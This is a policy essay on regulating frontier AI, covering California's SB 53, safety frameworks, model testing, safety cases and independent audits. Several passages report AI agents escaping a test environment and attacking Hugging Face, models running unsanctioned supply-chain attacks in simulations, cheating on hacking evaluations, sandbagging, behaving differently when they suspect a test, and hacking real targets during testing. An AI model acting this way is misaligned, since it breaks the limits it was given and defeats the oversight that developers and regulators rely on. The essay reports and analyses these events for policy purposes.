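A company that writes its own safety plan has a strong incentive to promise little. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard voluntary safety policies once they became inconvenient. Hermle and Leicht argued that investors who fund billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns.

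A company can keep its voluntary safety commitments separate from its legally binding ones. Anthropic, for example, wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that can go beyond the law. In February 2026 it dropped from the voluntary policy a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Since the pledge was not part of the compliance framework, dropping it openly did not breach SB 53. This separation lets a company state ambitions it would not risk making binding, but the public may not realise which of its promises are enforceable.

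*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from measures that at least one competitor had already adopted. The scores depend on what companies wrote down and how demanding the criteria were, so a careful company with a short framework would do badly. SB 53 sets no minimum for most of these points. It requires developers to describe their thresholds but lets them choose the level, so a framework near the bottom of this ranking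 could still be lawful.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, covers disclosure more broadly. It gives each company one point for each of 100 items it disclosed about how it built its flagship model, how the model performs and how people use it. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had also changed the items and the set of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The large frontier developers scored in the middle, which the researchers suggest is enough to avoid embarrassment. If so, publicity alone gives companies little reason to do better than average.

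Both studies came out before SB 53 took effect, so they measure what companies did voluntarily. Repeating them with the same criteria would help show whether the law has made frameworks more specific or only more carefully worded.

### Who checks?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, opposed using California's SB 53 as the national model. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), its paper on the law, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" when companies themselves report growing biological and cyber risks. SB 53 gives no agency the routine job of comparing a company's conduct with its framework, so the attorney general can sue only after someone notices a problem.

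In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. In the first public allegation of a breach, a watchdog group called the Midas Project said OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework requires at that level. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. Disclosure worked as intended up to that point, because the group could make its case only with the published framework and system card. But no regulator had approved the framework or settled its meaning beforehand, and a company that drafts its own obligations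 can benefit from their ambiguity.

A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

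The alleged conduct closely resembles what SB 53 prohibits, but the complaint's title page cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that it has since published detailed technical and independent reports. By early December 2026, no court had found a breach of SB 53 in either dispute.

Defenders of the law can point to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), which describes broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with California law. But a subpoena after an attack is a poor substitute for routine checks beforehand. Illinois's auditors and the EU's AI Office, which can demand the evidence behind a report, better answer the objection that the state is passive.

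### Should government set the rules itself?

Even an honest, closely checked company would be following a standard it chose itself. Critics argue that elected governments should decide how much risk the public bears. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum found no such standard in California's SB 53, and legislators removed it from the RAISE Act when they aligned the act with California's law.

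Brookings and the Carnegie guide both reply that disclosure builds the evidence for future regulation without freezing the technology. This defence depends on the disclosures informing later rules, and 2026 is an awkward test of whether they do. Policy moved quickly that year. In August, OpenAI asked California for more regulation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Around the start of December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

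The Hugging Face attack did more than any other event to change the debate, but it did not come to light through SB 53. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), OpenAI announced the attack itself, and the state said it fell below the law's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, now says choosing the narrower one was a mistake. A year is too short to rule out that disclosure produces useful evidence, but so far a public failure has influenced policy more than the required documents have.

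### The free speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies can invoke it too. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj treats the suit as a preview of arguments companies could raise against other transparency rules. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their disclosures instead of suing.

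American courts give governments fairly wide latitude to require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product, such as warning labels. They are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because the requirement forced them to take positions on contested subjects.

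Most of what SB 53 requires in a transparency report, such as a release date or a test result, looks factual. The required safety framework is more open to challenge, since a company might argue that deciding what counts as a catastrophic risk is a matter of opinion. The state can reply that it does not dictate the answer, and that the right to redact protects trade secrets. Requiring companies to send full documents to a regulator, as the EU does, would further protect trade secrets but give watchdog groups less to read.

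### Which risks disclosure reaches

Disclosure works best on dangers that a developer already tests for and can reduce by following its published commitments, such as a model helping users build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It is much less effective against dangers that the company has not thought to look for. Stelling and colleagues found that few frameworks include a systematic search for unknown risks.

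SB 53 only partly covers loss of control over AI inside a company. It requires the company's safety framework to address this risk, but it requires a transparency report only when the company releases a model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, so the public had no report on those versions beforehand.

Theft of model weights poses a different difficulty, because a detailed public account of a company's defences would also help a thief. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises to the Biden administration. The average score for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have excellent security and good reason not to describe it, but outsiders cannot tell them apart from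 companies with none.

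## Testing models and arguing that they are safe

Most of what developers disclose about severe risks comes from tests they run on their own models. The California and New York laws let developers choose the tests, most of which have no settled method. The US government's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is still drafting guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

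### Four kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks of different lengths and has found that the length of task they can finish on their own doubles every few months. A high score is good evidence that a model has the skill, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have used poor prompts, withheld a useful tool or stopped the model too early.

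A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do by putting it in situations where it could misbehave and counting how often it does. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Even if a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent runs, testers can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of such cases. A model that handles a million similar tasks a day could still misbehave about 3,000 times a day. The 0.3% figure also doesn't apply to situations that nobody simulated.

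Red-teaming can prove with a single successful attack that a model or its safeguards have a weakness, but it can't prove that they have none, because the experts have limited time to look. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems, so a model that had withstood human experts a month earlier might have failed against it.

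A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people do something, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. It is usually a randomised trial. It comes closest to showing how much a model would help someone cause harm, but it is slow and hard to run well. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who work on such studies and found problems at every stage. Their recommendations include shared libraries of standard tasks. Official guidance is also at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft in November, with comments open until February 2027.

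### From a biological risk to a decision

Suppose a company worries that its next model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. To turn that worry into a rule it can follow, it has to decide four things.

1. **The risk.** The company specifies who the attacker is, what they are trying to make and what help they already have. A novice with a search engine is a common choice.
2. **The tests.** It starts with cheap ones, such as questions about virology and about experiments that have gone wrong. If the model does as well as experts, the company moves on to red-teaming or an uplift study, with the safeguards switched off so that they don't hide what the model knows.
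3. **The threshold.** Before seeing any results, the company decides how much help is too much. It might choose a doubling of the share of novices who complete the key laboratory steps.
4. **The decision.** Above the threshold, the company adds safeguards and tightens security before release, or doesn't release the model. It also decides in advance what to do if the tests are inconclusive.

Companies can easily neglect that last point, and it has already mattered. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for help with such weapons, so it released the model with stricter protections. Under a different rule, a company could have released the model without them despite the same uncertainty.

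### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public uplift study in a biology laboratory shows how hard the threshold is to apply. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

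The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through each task. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

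This is weak evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

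A threshold set at a doubling of success falls inside both ranges. On the same data, the models would have passed if the law required a regulator to prove that they had crossed the threshold, but failed if the law required the developers to prove that they hadn't.

The trial also can't settle the question for later models. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in August. Two of the main obstacles were wrong sequences and novices' difficulty in getting good answers. Better models, or more practice with them, could reduce both. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology systems that make fewer sequence errors, and warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. But a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out. Their paper came out six months after the last session,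 and any study this long will probably describe models that companies have already replaced.

### Who runs the tests

Developers do most of the testing. They have full access to a model while it is still in training and can repeat a test whenever they change it, but they lose money when a bad result delays a launch.

Some developers hire outside evaluators. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer should have independent evaluators test each new frontier model unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. According to Kodama and Chen, the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. Where security allows, this access can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. Twenty business days is enough time for question sets and red-teaming but only half the length of the novice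 trial, so release decisions will usually depend on quicker, less direct tests.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still depend entirely on tests by companies or by assessors the companies choose. That is a fair description of most published claims, but "entirely" is too strong because governments also test models.

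The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST that the government has since renamed. Under its new name, it is in charge of unclassified tests for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models still unreleased. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.

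Government testers have their own problems with independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An official who answers to politicians with a strong interest in the AI industry may find it harder to publish an unwelcome result.

AISI does similar work in Britain, testing leading systems before and after release. Its access to unreleased models depends on the developers' cooperation, and AISI says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have all committed to work with it in their memoranda with the British government. The British and American bodies also test models together. Most recently, they tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it less capable at hacking than the leading American closed models.

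### Can a government insist on testing first?

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary framework for giving the US government early access to AI models. A developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that defend critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. This part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

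Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers nonetheless cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the order directs the agency to assess models whether or not their developers take part. This is true of models the agency can obtain on its own, such as the Chinese open-weight models that CAISSI has tested. But the order gives the NSA no power to demand a model that a company has not released.

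Outsiders can't judge how demanding the framework is. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September. The order also defines covered models only by their hacking ability. It would not cover a model that is unusually capable in biology but weak at hacking, so CAISI's voluntary agreements would be the main route for testing that model before release.

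Testing may also be less voluntary than it seems, because a company that refuses a request for it has to consider what else officials might do. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's most powerful models.

The EU has firmer powers. The AI Act requires testing of systemic-risk models and lets the AI Office demand access to them, but developers can release a model without waiting for the office to test it.

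### What tests miss

Testers can underestimate a model's abilities by giving it too little computation. Standard evaluations cap the amount an AI agent can use on a task. When AISI raised the caps, models solved harder tasks, and the apparent pace of progress among the most capable models changed. A criminal group or foreign government with a large budget would not be limited to the amount of computation used in the tests.

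Cheating also distorts scores. AISI found cheating in every one of its hacking evaluations in July 2026. For example, an agent that finds the answer on the test machine may score well without being able to break into a real network, though its willingness to ignore the rules is worrying. A model could also sandbag, or do badly on purpose, to hide an ability from testers. AISI has run contests to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

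A test result also applies only to the version and set-up tested. Developers update models after release, customers connect them to new tools, and anyone with a model's weights can train it further. In October 2026 AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but AISI warned that further training might undo it. A rule that requires tests only at release would not cover such changes.

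Models increasingly show signs of knowing that they are being tested. Developers' system cards from 2026 give examples, such as a model remarking in its written reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, a propensity evaluation measures little beyond its behaviour under observation. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

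It is difficult to hide the clues that tell a model it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside a sealed test environment and tried to remove identifying information. The agent still worked out AISI's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of AISI's research. The experiment shows that the agent could obtain this knowledge, but not that it would have used it to deceive anyone. Testers can make scenarios more realistic by copying ordinary use, but a realistic test of a dangerous act is hard to build without a real target.

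Some tests have accidentally reached real targets. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) notes that models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI hacked outside systems during testing. During a routine hacking evaluation at AISI, a government tester, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. Any law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities should therefore also cover the security of the test environment.

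### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have used them for decades, and AISI began sketching them for AI in 2024. A test result is one piece of evidence, and the developer has to explain why it supports the conclusion.

In a short example of a safety argument about biological risk, a company's main claim is that offering its model through its own servers for the next six months will not materially raise the chance that a novice makes a biological weapon. The company breaks this claim into four sub-claims.

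| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Even without safeguards, the model gives a novice little practical help | A laboratory uplift study | Participants were as able and determined as a real attacker |
| The safeguards block most of the help it could give | Four weeks of red-teaming | Attackers won't find a method that the red team missed |
| Outsiders can't run the model without its safeguards | Security tests of the company's servers | No employee will copy the weights |
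| The company will notice if any of this changes | Monitoring, and new tests after each update | Monitoring can spot misuse spread across many accounts |

A regulator could begin by examining the main claim. It gives no numerical threshold for "materially," and by referring only to a "novice," it leaves out a trained biologist who needs help with only one step.

The objections to the 2025 trial also apply to the uplift study. If its range of uncertainty includes a doubling of success, it doesn't show that the model helps only a little. The regulator could also ask how the participants used the model. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, and a determined attacker might make better use of the model.

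To test the safeguards, the regulator could have its own experts repeat the red-teaming with newer methods, such as AISI's automated jailbreaks. It could ask which employees can copy the weights, and whether anyone would know if they did. To check the monitoring, it could open several accounts, spread a suspicious project among them and see whether the company noticed. AISI already runs similar tests on the monitors that AI companies use internally.

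The main claim could be false even if all the sub-claims are true. For example, an attacker might use this model for the steps its safeguards allow and a downloaded model for the rest. A reviewer who used a checklist to examine each safeguard separately would probably miss this.

A safety case differs from a checklist mainly in who bears the burden of proof. A developer satisfies a checklist by running the listed tests, and if the list omits a danger, the regulator has to discover the omission. With a safety case, the developer has to show that its evidence covers the danger, and any gap counts against the developer. An inconclusive study like the 2025 trial would satisfy a checklist that required only a study, but it would leave a gap in a safety case. The EU's Code of Practice is already closer to a safety case, since developers must justify accepting the remaining risk. Whether a regulator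 should be able to block a model whose safety case fails is a question about licensing.

As models improve, the argument that they are safe has to change. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model is unable to carry out serious cyberattacks. By spring 2026 two models had completed one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. The developer of such a model has to rely much more on safeguards and monitoring, and it is harder to prove that these are reliable than to prove that a model lacks an ability.

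### Lessons from aircraft and oil platforms

Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry concluded that detailed rules had encouraged operators to focus on compliance instead of looking for hazards. This argument applies well to AI, where a fixed list of tests may not cover new dangers. But Britain changed much else about offshore safety at the same time, so it is difficult to say how much the safety cases themselves achieved.

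Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard and that its writers had left about 40% of the hazards they listed unresolved. Many of those involved had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. An AI company could easily make the same assumption about a new model because its earlier models had caused no disaster.

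Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the method has a deeper flaw because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She recommends that they try to prove it unsafe instead. A regulator could pay a separate team to write the opposing case.

AI developers also have less evidence about failures than engineers in older industries. An oil company can estimate how often a valve fails from years of records on similar valves. A developer has no such records for a model that is a few weeks old, and attackers deliberately look for its weak points. A safety case could therefore be a long document full of confident judgments that few officials are equipped to challenge. CAISSI and AISI employ some people who could challenge them, but neither can compel a developer to submit a safety case.

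## Independent audits

When a regulator can't demand a company's evidence, or lacks the staff to examine it, a law can make the company open its records to an independent auditor. The auditor compares evidence, such as test logs, emails or interviews, with a standard and signs a conclusion. The standard might be a statute, a technical norm or the company's own safety framework.

A check that lacks one of these parts can still be useful, but it isn't an audit. A red team that lists every weakness it finds has no standard for how many are acceptable. A company's internal safety team may have a clear standard and excellent evidence, but it isn't independent because it works for the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review of its argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which is no more independent than an internal team.

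### Following the plan and having a good plan

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own safety plan, while an adequacy audit checks whether the plan, or the model itself, is safe enough. A company can therefore pass a compliance audit and still fail an adequacy audit.

Suppose a company's framework says that before each release it will give the model 300 multiple-choice questions on virology, and will add safeguards if the model scores above 90%. The next model scores 84%, so the company releases it without the added safeguards. A compliance auditor confirms that staff ran the test on the final version, rescores the answers and checks that the right manager approved the release. The company passes the audit because it did what its framework said it would do.

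An adequacy auditor reviewing the same release fails the company, even though it has broken no rule. The auditor finds that professional virologists average only 60% on those questions, so the 90% threshold is far too high. The framework also doesn't test whether the model can work out why an experiment failed, which is where a novice most needs help.

Compliance is easier to audit than adequacy because the standard is already written down and most disputes are about facts. But a compliance audit is only as demanding as the company's plan, so a company could pass by following even the weakest of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded. Adequacy audits avoid this problem, but the auditor has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and people disagree about that.

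### What auditors need to see

An auditor's conclusions can't be stronger than its access allows.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the company's statements are complete and consistent with one another | Whether they are true |
| Ordinary use of the model | That a dangerous ability exists or a safeguard fails | That an ability is absent, since safeguards may be hiding it |
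| Deeper technical access, such as a version without safeguards or the model's raw reasoning | What the model can do underneath its safeguards, and whether it shows signs of recognising a test | How staff use the model, and whether they follow the company's procedures |
| Staff and internal records | Whether the company did what it said, and what it knew at the time | Anything that nobody recorded or that staff conceal |

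METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has worked at several of these levels. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem). OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its safety claims. This access is good for measuring abilities, but a questionnaire can't show whether the company's monitoring works.

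METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine internal models and non-public information. The pilot looked at whether AI agents used internally might start operating outside the companies' control. Nobody could answer that from a public product, because the risk depends on what permissions the agents have and who is monitoring them.

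### What Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require

The audit under Illinois's SB 315 mainly checks compliance. Akerman describes the auditor's job as checking whether developers follow their stated protocols. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, auditors must also evaluate whether internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require a similar yearly audit for large developers, plus an adequacy assessment for the very largest, probably about five companies.

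| | SB 315 audit | FRONTIER Act yearly audit | FRONTIER Act verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the developer follow its framework? | Has the developer substantially complied with its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Frequency | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Who may do it | An independent, experienced auditor | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An organisation with a federal licence |
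| What the public sees | A summary | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report |

Both laws give auditors access to internal material. SB 315 requires access to all necessary material, but the auditor must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

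The FRONTIER Act, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would give an auditor access to records, systems, staff and unredacted documents. The auditor's report would have to describe any material departure from the framework, assess the company's internal controls, explain the method and carry the lead auditor's signature. The bill is unclear about how much of this report officials would see. One clause gives them a redacted copy, while another requires developers to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

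For the largest developers, the bill creates independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests and methods for approval. The department would have to revoke the licence if the verifier departed seriously from its plan, if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the last case, the verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

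The verifier would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate the wording before officials saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to say how it will fix any faults, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the fixes are enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill sets no fine simply for failing an assessment, although the department's regulations could require some corrections.

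The bill's weak point is its standard for acceptable protections. Protections are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. For example, a medical model might be likely to save 5,000 lives but have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. On a literal reading, the model passes because the expected death toll is 1,000. Many people would refuse that gamble, and it is odd to leave the choice to a private contractor.

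### When the company picks and pays the auditor

Both laws let the developer choose its auditor. The FRONTIER Act forbids linking an auditor's pay to the result of the yearly audit, which stops the most blatant kind of bribe. But an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that dislikes a report can hire another auditor. Licensing is only a limited remedy, because several licensed verifiers could compete to be the most lenient.

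Financial auditing has long had this problem. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid the firm about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron is only one case, and the best evidence on how common the problem is and what would fix it comes from an experiment on factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

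The state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. Plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new rules.

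Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, so the plants had no say over the auditors' income. Separate technical teams repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched those of the technical teams.

The old system was nearly worthless. Under it, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest auditors.

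Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, with the biggest cuts at the dirtiest plants. This matters more than the improvement in reporting, since the point of an audit is to change what companies do.

The experiment can't show which of the changes produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. It also tested an unusually favourable case for auditing. A technician can measure soot again next week and expect a similar number, but two competent people could disagree about whether an AI company's monitoring is adequate. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign at random, while very few organisations can assess a frontier model.

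The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains one of the three main reforms. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, much as technical teams rechecked the soot readings in Gujarat. The bill doesn't include random assignment or central payment. The updated version that Trahan outlined in November would come closer to Gujarat's system by letting the government assign evaluators. But if the developer still negotiates the fee, the evaluator would still have some incentive to please the developer. Officials could also choose evaluators for political reasons. Picking evaluators at random from a list of qualified organisations would reduce both problems.

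### When companies decide whether a law applies to them

Even good auditors can't help if companies don't hire them, a problem New York City encountered with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor calculate whether it favours people of a particular sex or race, and must publish a summary. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and the employer first decides whether its tool does.

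For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to candidates that the law requires. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the employers without a published audit were breaking the law, since some might not have used an automated hiring tool and others might have decided that their tool fell outside the law's definition. They called this situation null compliance.

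For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people involved in the city's audits. They found that even when companies took part, auditors struggled to get data from the firms that sell the tools, and the law's definitions left them unsure what a good audit involved. The city's enforcement may also have missed violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's own staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

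Frontier AI laws are less vulnerable to this failure because coverage depends mainly on compute and money, and a company with billions in revenue would struggle to pass as small. But developers would still have discretion over other decisions. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would make the first judgment about whether a change to its model is big enough to need a new report, and an auditor who visits once a year might not learn of a wrong decision until many months later. Regulators could reduce the ambiguity by requiring companies to claim exemptions in writing.

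### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have let outside assessors evaluate their models before any law required it, and the terms have improved quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) described third-party assessment as a way to confirm or add evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. Seven months later, OpenAI's legal and communications staff still had to approve the text of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR published it.

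In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and said Anthropic would do so unilaterally. In October six METR staff received company hardware, workspace, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, a Japanese news site reported (Akinai, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

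OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and that the two organisations are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that such ties could disqualify an accountant.

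He wrote a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of his case, but the rest still holds. A bank can't dismiss its examiner, who works for the state. METR has no power to give orders, and a company unhappy with it could decline to renew the arrangement. Its influence comes from being able to publish, so the rules on redaction matter a great deal.

### What METR found

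METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report give an early indication of what such assessors can achieve. In the report, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, is unlikely. The report is structured much like a safety case, supporting this conclusion with smaller claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that Anthropic would probably catch or limit the harm if they misbehaved.

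In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. This was their best guess, and they based it mainly on the limits of what the models could do rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, because of examples it had left out of the public version.

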